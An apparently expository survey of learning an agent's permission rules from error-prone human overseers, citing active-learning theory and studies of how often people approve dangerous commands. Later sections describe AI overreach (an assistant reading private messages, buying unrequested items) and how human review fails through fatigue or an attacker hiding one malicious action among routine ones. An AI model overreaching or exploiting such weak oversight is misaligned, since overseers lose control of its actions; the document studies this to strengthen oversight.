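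The proof constructs a manager who is hard to learn from. With these numbers, one routine case makes up 76% of the agent's work, and the manager always permits it. Nine contested cases share the other 24%. On each of them, the manager gives one answer seven times in twelve and the other five times in twelve, and the agent doesn't know which answer is more common. The best rule always follows the more common answer and still disagrees with the manager on 24% × 5/12 = 10% of the work. To come within one percentage point of that rule, the agent must identify the more common answer in at least three quarters of the contested cases.

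Choosing the questions cleverly doesn't help, because answers about one contested case provide no information about the others. By the capacity formula, an answer that is wrong five times in twelve provides about 0.02 bits. Each answer provides even less when more accuracy is required. When ε is 0.001, the construction uses a manager who gives the favoured answer only 51% of the time, so each answer provides less than 0.0003 bits.

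*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the standard noise-free example, a single threshold such as a spending limit. To reach an error rate of ε, a learner that receives random examples needs a number proportional to 1/ε, while one that chooses its questions needs only about log(1/ε). Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore takes the second learner three or four more questions. In the agnostic case it takes a hundred times as many, so the exponential saving disappears. With independent errors at a fixed rate of 10%, the saving remains, because every answer still provides about half a bit of information. An average error rate of 10% doesn't guarantee this, because a manager could have that average by always being right on four fifths of the work and answering at random on the rest.

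More informative kinds of question don't restore the saving either. In *Robust Interactive Learning* (Balcan and Hanneke, 2011), the agent can show the overseer a list of cases and ask for one with a particular label, such as one the overseer would forbid. The lower bound is still of order dη²/ε², and the paper's algorithm nearly reaches it. On contested cases like those above, an agent could find such a case itself by asking about single cases at random, which would take 2.4 questions on average. The same results apply when the agent shows the overseer a proposed rule with a sample of cases and asks for one that the rule gets wrong.

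### How noise levels the classes

When answers are truthful, the structure of a class can matter much more than its VC dimension. The class of spending limits and the class with at most one forbidden combination both have VC dimension 1, yet the first needs ten questions and the second needs 1,024. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, found that this difference largely disappears under heavy noise. They use Tsybakov's noise model, which limits the share of cases where the answers are nearly evenly split. When that limit is loose, all classes of the same VC dimension need roughly the same number of questions to reach a given accuracy, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is because most of the questions are used to determine which of two almost equally common answers is right, which takes about the same number of questions for any class.

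When the noise is light, the structure of the class of rules matters again. Hanneke and Yang measure this structure by the *star number*, which is the size of the largest set of cases where, for some rule in the class and each case in the set, another rule in the class disagrees with it on that case but agrees on the rest of the set. It is 2 for spending limits and 1,024 for rules with at most one forbidden combination. The structure also matters when each answer has a fixed maximum error rate below one half.

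Their result concerns approximate learning, so it doesn't make a rare prohibition easy to find. Their algorithm limits how many questions it asks about cases where the answers are split almost evenly, because choosing the less common answer there adds little to the error. This would suit a permission system, since an office agent could stop asking about such a case and leave the decision to the manager whenever it comes up.

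Choosing questions still helps in the agnostic setting, though by less. For the blocklist example, random sampling needs on the order of dη/ε² examples, or 10,000, compared with a lower bound of 1,000 for chosen questions. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, proved that every class allows a saving of this kind, which had been unclear for two decades. In the leading term, the number of questions is the number of random examples multiplied by a factor proportional to η, so the saving is greatest when η is small and the best rule fits the answers well. Earlier general results included other factors that could cancel out the saving for some classes.

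If the agent can't tell whether its assumptions hold, it can use a safeguard that Nowak proposes. It divides its questions into three equal parts:

1. It runs the reweighting method and keeps the best rule.
2. It asks about random cases from its work and finds the rule that fits those answers best.
3. It asks about random cases on which the two rules disagree, and chooses the rule that makes fewer mistakes.

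On average, the chosen rule's error exceeds that of the better of the two rules by at most √(3/n), where n is the total number of questions. With 300 questions the difference is at most ten percentage points, and with 30,000 it is at most one. If the assumptions hold, the agent needs only a constant multiple of the number of questions that reweighting alone would need.

The learner can also accept a less accurate rule. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studies points systems and aims for an error of at most a constant multiple of η, plus ε. Because the learner doesn't know η, it tries several guesses and then compares the resulting rules, which takes a number of questions that grows only as a power of log(1/ε). The resulting error may be acceptable when η is 0.1%. If η is 10%, even a multiple of two allows one wrong decision in five, so it would be better to look for a class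 of rules that fits the manager more closely.

### Experts who usually choose well

An agent can also learn by watching what an expert does. Bad choices then play the role of wrong answers, and their frequency depends on how much is at stake. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that the probability of choosing action a in situation s is proportional to

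exp(β Q(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the expert can expect from taking the action and then acting as well as possible, and β measures how reliable the expert is. If β is 2 and one of two actions is worth one point more than the other, the expert chooses the better one 88% of the time. If the difference is only a tenth of a point, this falls to 55%, so mistakes are most common when the options are close in value, as with the spending limit.

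Earlier theory assumed a perfect expert, from whom one demonstration in each situation is enough. Bajgar and colleagues give the first guarantee for a learner that chooses which demonstrations to request from an imperfect expert. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected reward comes within ε of the best possible. The learner keeps a probability for each candidate reward function. Any action could be no better than its current choice, slightly better or substantially better. The learner requests a demonstration from the starting situation that should give it the most information about which of these is true for each action.

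This avoids a problem with simpler methods that request demonstrations wherever the expert's behaviour is hardest to predict. If two actions are equally good, the expert will keep choosing randomly between them, however much the learner already knows. Bajgar and colleagues show that one earlier method can keep requesting demonstrations in such a situation forever and learn nothing. An office agent could make the same mistake by repeatedly asking about a case where the manager has no preference.

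The learner can outperform the expert, because it can learn what the expert is trying to achieve without copying the random mistakes. But the method requires a known value of β, and the experiments use small grid worlds with simulated experts. Demonstrations are also only indirect evidence of what the agent is permitted to do. A manager who never deletes old files may still be happy for the agent to delete them, and a manager who spends £5,000 without asking anyone may not want the agent to do the same.

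## When mistakes repeat or overseers disagree

Repeating a question helps only if the manager might answer differently the next time. Suppose the manager doesn't want files to leave the organisation but thinks of the outside backup provider as part of it. The manager will approve copying files to the provider however often the agent asks. This is a *persistent error*, a wrong answer that the same overseer gives every time. Repeating a question makes a wrong majority less and less likely when errors are independent, but if one answer in ten is persistently wrong, the chance of a wrong majority stays at 10%.

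Repeating a query can also do harm if the agent assumes that errors are independent. It grows more confident with each matching answer, so a few false approvals of the same action can leave it almost certain of the wrong label. The agent needs answers about other cases or from other people to detect a persistent error.

### How many wrong answers a class of rules can absorb

*The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) uses two models of a faulty respondent from earlier work by Angluin and co-authors. In both, an adversary picks a set of questions in advance. A *limited oracle* answers "I don't know" to those questions, and a *malicious oracle* answers them wrongly. Both answer all other questions correctly and give the same answer if the agent repeats a question. The agent doesn't know which questions are in the set, or how many.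 Alanazi and colleagues use the malicious oracle as a simple model of someone who misunderstands some questions, or who gets annoyed and answers a few wrongly on purpose.

Whether the agent can still find the exact rule depends on how much the rules in the class differ. Suppose two rules disagree on d cases. If the manager answers "I don't know" to all d, the remaining answers fit both rules equally well. Wrong answers to only half of the d cases also make the rules indistinguishable, because the answers then contradict each rule equally often. If d is the smallest difference between any two rules in the class, an agent that asks about every case can always find the exact rule despite either d − 1 missing answers or fewer than d/2 wrong ones, by picking the rule that contradicts the fewest answers.

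| What the manager's rule could be | Smallest difference between two rules, in cases | Missing answers it can always absorb | Wrong answers it can always absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most three of the ten features matter | 128 | 127 | 63 |
| Exactly one combination is forbidden | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Any listed feature forbids the action | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| An extra risk feature never turns a no into a yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
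| A spending limit from £0 to £1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 128 in the first row is a standard result from the theory of error-correcting codes. In the second row, a manager who wrongly approves the one forbidden combination has approved everything, so the agent can tell that one of the 1,024 answers is wrong, but not which one. In the last row, limits of £299 and £300 differ only on whether the agent may spend £300, so the agent cannot tell the two limits apart if the manager always gets that question wrong.

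These figures describe the worst pair of rules in each class, and a particular manager's rule may tolerate many more wrong answers. A blocklist of three features differs from every other blocklist on at least 64 cases, so the agent can still identify it after 31 wrong answers. But the agent must ask about all 1,024 cases to get this protection. Asking fewer questions leaves it fewer answers to check against each other. The ten-question method asks about each feature only once, so a single wrong answer produces a wrong list.

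### Preferences that depend on circumstances

Alanazi and colleagues show how an agent can get some of this protection with fewer questions. They study *conditional preference networks*, which describe what someone prefers for each attribute of an option and how that preference depends on other attributes. For example, a manager might want a colleague copied in on external emails but not internal ones. For each question, the person compares two options that differ in one attribute, such as the same email with and without the colleague copied in.

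With ten yes/no attributes there are 5,120 such questions. Suppose each preference depends on at most one other attribute. The manager's wish to copy in a colleague on external emails determines the answers to 256 questions, one for each combination of the eight attributes that don't affect this preference. If the manager answers none of them, the agent cannot learn the preference. In general, with n attributes and preferences that depend on at most k others, 2^(n−1−k) missing answers are enough to make exact learning impossible. If a preference may depend on all nine other attributes, one missing answer is enough.

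Exact learning is still possible if the faulty answers are spread out. The agent asks the nine related questions that each change one other attribute, and takes the majority answer. If the preference depends on only one other attribute, at least eight of the nine have the same true answer as the original question. The majority is then right even if the manager leaves six of the nine unanswered, since at most one of the three remaining answers can differ from the original's. It is also right if the manager answers two of the nine wrongly. The method tolerates fewer faults when preferences depend on more attributes. When they may depend on three other attributes, the theorem allows only two missing answers out of nine and no wrong ones.

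Allowing for wrong answers takes about n times as many questions. For ten attributes with at most one dependency each, the method needs up to 56 questions when every answer is right and up to 504 when some may be wrong. With a limited oracle, the agent needs the extra questions only where the manager doesn't answer.

*Active learning using region-based sampling* (2023) also avoids relying on repeated questions. Its algorithm asks about each case at most once and uses answers from the surrounding region to determine its label.

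An agent can also settle for a nearly correct rule. Hanneke's *Teaching Dimension and the Complexity of Active Learning* (2007) gave the first nontrivial general upper bound on the number of labels a learner needs when errors are persistent. The bound uses a generalised form of the extended teaching dimension. This suits the problem because a manager who makes persistent errors may give answers that no rule in the class fits.

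### Mistakes near the boundary

Taking a majority vote over similar cases fails if the wrong answers cluster together. They probably will, because people find it hardest to judge cases close to the line between permitted and forbidden. An agent that uses bisection quickly narrows its queries to those cases.

Such questions may even have no correct answer. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes a 1992 study in which Baum and Lang, to train a neural network, asked people to label images of handwritten characters that a learning program had generated. Many of the images contained no recognisable symbol, only an artificial hybrid of characters. A program looking for the line between two characters will naturally produce images partway between them. Settles contrasts this with a "robot scientist" that designed its own experiments on yeast and got its answers from whether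 the yeast grew, not from human judgement. Its choice of experiments cut the cost of materials a hundredfold compared with random experiments.

One remedy is to ask only about cases close to real ones. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) studies questions that differ from a real example in only a few features. When the agent worked out from the wiping of customer records that irreversible deletion was banned, its last two questions were about actions four changes away from the real one. If it puts each feature back before removing the next, it still asks five questions, but each is about an action only one change away. The action becomes permissible only when "deletes data" or "cannot be undone" is removed, so those two features form the prohibition.

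This works only if the action breaks a single prohibition. If it breaks two, there may be no single feature whose removal makes it permissible, and then the agent learns nothing about which features matter. The paper also proves that for some kinds of rule, including finite automata, local questions give no real help even when they may change nearly all the features.

Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1995), in *Learning with unreliable boundary queries*, instead accept that answers near the boundary may be wrong or "don't care". They assume that the learner will never have to classify a case from that region, so the boundary's exact position doesn't matter. Under this assumption, the learner can learn rules that combine two points systems, as well as several kinds of rule based on forbidden combinations. The assumption is less safe for an office agent, which will sometimes get borderline requests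 and would need to refer them to the manager.

### How boundary errors change the number of questions

Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, study errors that become more common towards the boundary. For a spending limit, let Δ be the distance between the limit and the amount in question. They assume that the chance of a wrong answer is at most

½(1 − CΔ^β),

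where C and β are constants. At the limit itself, the answer may be no better than a coin toss. To find the limit to within ε, the agent then needs a number of questions that grows as 1/ε^(2β), ignoring logarithmic factors. At a distance ε, the right answer leads the wrong one by only about ε^β, and detecting a lead of that size takes about 1/ε^(2β) answers.

When the error rate is 10% at every amount, halving ε adds about two questions. With boundary errors and β = 1, halving ε quadruples the number of questions. Yan and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this growth rate in general.

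An "I don't know" adds far fewer questions than a wrong answer does. If the manager never answers wrongly but declines to answer more often near the limit, with the chance of an answer proportional to Δ^β, the number of questions grows only as 1/ε^β. For β = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 100 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The missing answers are also evidence of where the limit is. If the manager says "I don't know" more often at £500 than at £250, the limit is probably closer to £500. This inference fails if the manager is equally unsure over a wide range of amounts.

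These rates assume that the manager decides afresh each time. If the manager always gives the same wrong answer about £300, asking about £300 again won't correct it. Offering "I don't know" as an answer therefore makes sense, so that the manager doesn't have to guess.

### The most informative question may get the worst answer

Suppose the agent knows that the limit is between £250 and £350, with every amount equally likely. If the manager always answers truthfully, asking about £300 provides one bit of information, and asking about £250 provides none, because the agent already knows that £250 is allowed. Now suppose the chance of a wrong answer is 50% for an amount at the limit and falls steadily to zero for amounts £100 away. Asking about £300 then provides only 0.06 bits, while asking about £250 provides 0.09. The limit is always within £50 of £300, so the manager's answer about £300 is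 wrong at least a quarter of the time. The manager would refuse £250 only by mistake, but would make that mistake mostly when the limit is close to £250, so a refusal suggests that the limit is low.

An agent that ignores this may ask worse questions than one that picks cases at random. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) notes that a learner that focuses on cases near the boundary can waste questions on cases that are likely to be labeled incorrectly, which random sampling may avoid. It also shows that this strategy can do worse than random sampling when each case has many measurements, even if every label is correct. An agent should therefore weigh how well a question would divide the remaining rules against how likely the manager is to answer correctly.

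### When several overseers disagree

Suppose three people oversee the office agent, and each has a blocklist with a single feature. The finance manager forbids spending money, the IT manager forbids deleting data, and the data protection officer forbids touching personal data. They decide by majority vote.

An action that only spends money passes by two votes to one, as does one that only deletes data, but an action that does both fails by two votes to one. No blocklist can permit the first two actions and forbid the third, so the majority's rule is not a blocklist, even though each overseer's rule is. If the agent assumes a blocklist and asks the group about each of the ten features separately, it gets ten approvals and concludes that it may do anything. It might then pay a contractor to erase customer records, which all three overseers forbid.

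The agent can avoid this by asking each person separately. Ten questions to each overseer, 30 in total, reveal all three blocklists, and the agent can then combine them under whichever voting rule the organisation chooses. The choice makes a large difference to what the agent may do:

| How the group decides | Cases permitted | Cases forbidden | Cases referred back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 512 | 512 | 0 |
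| Permit only if all three permit | 128 | 896 | 0 |
| Permit or forbid only if all three agree, otherwise ask | 128 | 128 | 768 |

Requiring unanimous permission keeps the rule simple, because the agent must avoid any feature on anyone's list and the combined list is again a blocklist. If the organisation wants only this rule, ten questions to the whole group are enough, as long as anyone who objects speaks up. But each overseer then has a veto, even on matters outside their job. Using the third label, "ask", avoids overruling anybody, but here the agent would refer three quarters of the cases back to people who already disagree about them. The label is more useful when the overseers agree on most of the agent's routine work.

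The methods also handle mistakes differently. Suppose the three overseers hold the same rule and each answers wrongly 10% of the time, independently of the other two. A majority vote then permits 2.8% of forbidden actions and refuses 2.8% of permissible ones. Requiring unanimous permission reduces wrongful permissions to 0.1% but raises wrongful refusals to 27.1%. With the third label, both error rates are 0.1%, and the agent refers 27% of actions back.

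Asking several people can therefore expose a persistent error that repeated questions to one person would not. This fails if they share the misunderstanding, as colleagues with the same training may. When overseers disagree, the agent can't tell from their answers alone whether one is mistaken or has a different rule. Labernia and colleagues, as described by Alanazi and colleagues, treat individual differences as noise around a preference that the whole group shares. This may be reasonable for film recommendations, but an agent that treated permissions this way could dismiss the data protection officer's objections as errors because nobody else raises them. The organisation has to decide whose judgement counts on which questions before the agent can treat any answer as wrong.

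### Proving that one action is permitted

Even if wrong answers prevent the agent from identifying the whole rule, it may still be able to prove that a particular action is permitted. *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) defines a *b-robust certificate* as a set of labelled cases that proves the label of another case even if up to b of the labels are wrong. Every rule in the class that contradicts at most b of the labels must give that other case the same label, so this label is correct if the overseer's rule is in the class and at most b of the labels in the set are wrong.

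Take the proposal to email a customer list to a supplier at eleven at night. Suppose the manager has a blocklist and has already permitted three other actions:

| Permitted action | Leaves the organisation | Cannot be undone | Touches personal data | Contacts a third party | Outside working hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing a customer list to the supplier during the day | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
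| Emailing an order form to the supplier at night | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Opening a customer record at night | no | no | yes | no | yes |

Each of the proposal's five features appears in at least two of these actions. A blocklist that forbids the proposal must contain at least one of those features, so it contradicts at least two of the manager's answers. If at most one answer is wrong, the manager's rule permits the proposal. For any blocklist and at most b wrong answers, the test is whether each feature of the proposed action appears in at least b + 1 permitted actions.

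If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the agent would obtain this proof for a forbidden proposal at most 1% of the time, because the manager would have to give at least two false approvals. If the agent asked a single direct question instead, the manager would give a false approval 10% of the time. But one misunderstanding can cause several wrong answers, so b has to count wrong answers rather than misunderstandings. For example, a manager who thinks of the supplier as part of the organisation may wrongly approve both emails to the supplier.

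The proof also fails if the manager forbids combinations, such as emailing personal data outside working hours. If the agent can assume only that extra risk never turns a no into a yes, the three answers prove nothing about the proposal. The agent would need two permitted actions that each have all five features, such as the proposal itself and the same email with a payment attached.

Blum and colleagues describe a general way to build such proofs. The agent collects b + 1 separate sets of answers, each of which would prove the prediction if all its answers were right. A rule that contradicts at most b answers must agree with at least one whole set, so it makes the same prediction. For some classes this takes many answers. For example, if exactly one of 1,024 combinations is forbidden, proving which one it is from answers about the others takes 1,023 answers when all are right and 2,046 when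 one may be wrong.

Asking about the combination directly is much easier. If there are at most b errors in total, b + 1 matching answers are enough, and asking 2b + 1 times guarantees at least b + 1 correct answers. With persistent errors, repeating a question can produce more than b wrong answers, so the agent has to ask different people. It needs three overseers who share the same rule to allow for one being mistaken.

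Proofs from random cases take longer near the boundary. Blum and colleagues measure how close a case is by ε_x, the smallest share of the agent's work on which a rule that labels the case wrongly would differ from the true rule. The number of random cases needed grows as

(b + d log(1/ε_x) + log(1/δ)) / ε_x,

where d is the VC dimension and δ the chance of failing to obtain a proof. They show that this bound is the best possible up to a constant factor.

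For example, suppose the spending limit is £300 and requests for every whole amount from £0 to £1,000 are equally common. To prove that £250 is allowed even if one answer is wrong, the agent needs approvals for two different amounts between £250 and £300. With truthful answers, that takes about 40 random requests on average, compared with about 190 to prove that £290 is allowed. No amount above £300 is allowed, so the agent needs a second overseer to confirm £300 itself.

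## How reliably people answer permission questions, and what that does to the count

Real overseers can err much more often than the 10% or 20% that is convenient to assume when calculating how many questions an agent needs to ask. In a test by Anthropic, most people approved a dangerous request that appeared in the middle of a coding session.

### One dangerous command among many routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what appeared to be an ordinary coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

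Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The share who did fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode, the model that now reviews Claude Code's actions by default, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well late in a session.

With this many testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. Other limits matter more:

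- The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command.
- Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether the same person would approve it again.
- Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, or whether it chose the timing of the dangerous one at random. If it didn't, the people who reached fifty prompts may have differed from the rest.

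Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code. It published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default, where it also reported that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. This doesn't show that the 13.6% is wrong, but it would be useful for researchers without a commercial stake to repeat the study.

Evidence from everyday use is weaker. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, but most prompts are harmless, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. Standing rules are better evidence of carelessness. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any command through.

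Some bad approvals come from uninformative prompts rather than inattention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Asking the same person again wouldn't help, because the second prompt would be just as uninformative.

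### People who wrote their own rules

The participants in Yan's study, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other 7, such as reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass, were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

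Yan compared three ways of giving permission. The first group approved or refused every action. In the second, a model let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten to the participants, including all those that overreached. The third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never".

| How people gave permission | People | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
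|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 34 | 60% | 40% |
| Only actions that a model passed on | 44 | 54% | 46% |
| Their own standing rules | 35 | 40% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. Most of their rules were set to "ask", so they were asked about 199 of their 245 overreach actions, and they approved 133. The rules that decided without asking blocked 31 overreach actions and allowed 15, so most of the overreach that got through did so because people approved it when asked.

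After statistical adjustment, the rule writers blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The 14.5-point gap between the rule writers and the model-assisted group was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs.

Yan can't say why the rule writers approved more, because the designs differed in several ways at once. The participants' choices had no real consequences. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment ended, although the first 100 submissions gave a similar result.

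Another problem with counting these approvals as errors is that overreach here means going outside the assigned task, whether or not the participant wants the action. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it, and then the yes is a truthful answer about what that person permits.

### How often people reverse their own answers

Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants how they would want the assistant to handle eight similar situations. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later set the standing rule to "ask" and then faced the action. Participants approved the action in 24 of these cases (43%). The early question was hypothetical, so some of them may have reconsidered once they saw the details.

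Researchers have measured reversals more carefully with moral questions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated some pairs of patients in every session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, which analyzed 52 people, participants departed from their own more common answer 12% to 14% of the time on controversial choices, and at most 1% of the time on choices where nearly everybody agreed. Someone who departs from their usual answer 14% of the time will, if asked the same question twice, give different answers about 24% of the time.

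On controversial pairs, people took longer to give answers that differed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain the reversals. Reversals were most common when the two patients seemed about equally deserving by the participant's own standards. Boerstler and colleagues also cite a study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their verdict.

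Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people and found that they reversed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, again more often for difficult choices. They also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some people had begun to consider fewer factors, while others seemed to vary at random. An agent should follow a real change of mind and ignore random variation, but it can't easily use yes/no answers to distinguish the two.

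Permission decisions on phones look even less consistent, but for a different reason. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, asked 131 Android users about once a day whether they would have allowed an app's recent access to their data. For the median user, the first answer about an app and a type of data matched about 85% of the later ones. Just under half of the users made finer distinctions, such as whether they were using the app at the time, and for them the figure was only 64%. Many of these reversals weren't errors, because those users were following a rule that depended on something "this app may read my location" leaves out. If a manager seems to contradict an earlier answer, the agent should check whether its list of features is incomplete before it assumes the manager made a mistake.

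For clear-cut cases, reversals hardly affect the count. If 1% of answers depart from the person's usual one, the minimum for ten bits rises from ten questions to 11 under the capacity formula for equal error rates. At 14%, it rises to 24. Both figures depend on the usual answer being right, but people can be consistently wrong. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants who wrongly believed that an agent needed a piece of data shared it about 78% of the time, despite a warning with every question that the agent might collect too much, compared with about 38% when they recognised that the data was unnecessary.

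### What one answer is worth

Suppose, as an illustration, that the office manager answers permission questions the way Anthropic's testers answered prompts. The manager's false approval rate would then be 86.4%. False refusals would be much rarer, so the formula for equal error rates wouldn't apply.

Let a be the chance that the manager refuses a permitted case, b the chance that the manager refuses a forbidden one, and π the share of questions that concern forbidden cases. On average, an answer carries

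I = H(πb + (1 − π)a) − πH(b) − (1 − π)H(a)

bits, where H is the binary entropy. The first term measures how unpredictable the answers are. The other two subtract the unpredictability that is only noise. The capacity is the largest value of I for any choice of π.

If the manager never refuses a permitted case (a = 0) and refuses 13.6% of forbidden ones (b = 0.136), the capacity is about 0.0755 bits per question. The agent reaches it when 37% of its questions concern forbidden cases. Learning ten bits, enough to settle a ten-feature blocklist or a spending limit, then takes at least 10/0.0755, or about 132, questions. If the manager also refuses 3% of permitted cases, the capacity falls to about 0.029 bits and the minimum rises to about 345 questions.

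| Point in the session | Forbidden cases refused | Bits per answer, no false refusals | Questions for ten bits | Bits per answer, 3% false refusals | Questions for ten bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 0.096 | 105 | 0.044 | 230 |
| Whole study | 13.6% | 0.075 | 132 | 0.029 | 345 |
| After fifty prompts | 5% | 0.027 | 371 | 0.0019 | about 5,300 |

The last figure is large because a manager who refuses 5% of forbidden cases and 3% of permitted ones gives almost the same answers to both. If the two rates were equal, the answers would carry no information about which cases are forbidden.

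The calculation rests on assumptions that nobody has tested together:

- The manager is as careless when describing a rule as the testers were when a prompt interrupted their work. A manager who sits down to answer questions is probably more attentive.
- Every forbidden case has the same chance of a false approval. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, so subtler cases might fare worse.
- Each error is independent of the others.
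- The agent knows both error rates. The 3% is the share of prompts that Claude Code users refuse, so using it treats nearly all of their refusals as mistakes.

The results are minimums, so a practical strategy may need many more questions. For rules in which extra risk never turns a no into a yes, the minimum is about 3,500 questions if people never falsely refuse and about 9,100 if they sometimes do, compared with 462 when every answer is truthful.

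The estimate from Yan's participants is much more hopeful. Those asked to approve each action refused about 60% of the overreaching actions and 6% of the necessary ones. If the assigned task defines the right answer, each response could carry up to 0.27 bits, so getting ten bits would take about 37 questions. They saw only 18 prompts, however, all in plain language and about everyday matters. How much information an answer carries therefore depends heavily on how and when the agent asks.

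### Why a majority vote makes matters worse

Repeating a question and taking the majority works only if most answers are right. With a false approval rate of 86.4%, most answers about a forbidden case are wrong, so a larger vote is more likely to approve it:

| Answers in the vote | Chance that a forbidden case passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% |
| 3 | 95.0% |
| 5 | 98.0% |
| 7 | 99.2% |

The agent can't correct for these errors by reversing the manager's answers, because the manager also says yes to nearly everything that is permitted. Reversing them would work if the manager were wrong this often about every kind of case.

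The agent should instead weigh each answer by how likely it would be if the case were permitted and if it were forbidden. Suppose the two are equally likely and the manager never refuses a permitted case. A no then proves that the case is forbidden, while a yes only lowers the chance that it is forbidden from 50% to 46%. If the manager wrongly refuses 3% of permitted cases, a no multiplies the odds of "forbidden" by about 4.5 and a yes multiplies them by 0.89, so it takes about 13 approvals to offset one refusal.

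A simple version of this idea treats a case as forbidden if anyone refuses it. After 21 independent answers, the agent would catch a forbidden case 95% of the time. But if 3% of answers about permitted cases are false refusals, it would also wrongly forbid 47% of the permitted cases it checked this way.

An agent that asks about all 1,024 combinations once has only a 13.6% chance of finding a single hidden prohibition. Even without false refusals, it would need 21 passes, or 21,504 questions, to have a 95% chance.

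The 21 answers also have to be independent, and nothing in the study suggests that 21 answers from one person would be. Answers from 21 people who each saw the case once might be closer to independent.

### Fewer questions at a time

The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that an agent should ask its questions in short sessions. In the illustration, an early answer is worth about three and a half times as much as a late one without false refusals, and about 23 times as much with 3% false refusals. If a manager stayed as alert as the early testers for 25 questions at a time, the 230 questions in the table would take ten sessions.

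If the reviewer tires, a system that asks for permission more often can be less safe than one that asks less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows this by simulating 125 actions by a coding agent. A guard program scores each action for risk and passes the riskier ones to a reviewer. The reviewer is perfect for a fixed number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When reliability starts to fall after 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions get through if the reviewer sees every action, compared with 42% if the reviewer sees only the riskiest 64%.

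An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that passes on most routine actions lets the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions.

Turan says these results follow from an assumed pattern of fatigue and aren't measurements of people. The assumption may also be too optimistic, since even early in a session, Anthropic's testers blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands than the most exhausted reviewer in Turan's model. If attention is that low from the start, shorter sessions help but don't solve the problem.

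### Planted cases with known answers

To weigh a manager's answers properly, the agent needs to know how often the manager makes each kind of mistake. One way to find out is to include questions with known answers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting known-bad actions into the approval stream and counting how many the overseers catch. It also suggests comparing the overseers' decisions on real past cases, made under normal workload, with decisions people make on those cases when they have enough time.

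*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes missing planted errors as direct evidence that a person's judgement has deteriorated. It also suggests rotating people between tasks and excluding anyone who would benefit from an approval from the review.

Measuring the error rate takes many questions. Estimating a catch rate of about 14% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 180 planted cases, which is more than the 132 questions needed for ten bits. With 45 cases, the margin would be about ten points. An organisation could pool results from several overseers, but it would then learn only their average reliability.

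Planted cases are most useful when errors are persistent, which is also when repeating a question is useless. Suppose 13.6% of overseers catch every dangerous case and the rest catch none. One planted case then separates the two groups, and an answer from someone who passes is completely reliable. If everyone has the same 13.6% chance each time, passing one test doesn't help predict the next answer. Anthropic's study is consistent with either pattern, because each tester saw only one dangerous command.

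Few organisations seem to have run such checks on the people whose judgement matters most. AI companies use models to monitor most of what their agents do, and pass a small remainder to people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff review about 50 records of agent activity a week, which it estimates is less than 0.01% of the total. It found no published test of how many problems those human reviewers catch.

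### Reviewing whole plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single prompts. The low rejection rate for prompts limits how much the agent can learn from each answer, even if every answer is right. The answer to a prompt carries at most H(0.03), or 0.19 bits, while the answer to a plan can carry up to 0.96 bits. A plan also covers many actions, so the user has fewer decisions to make.

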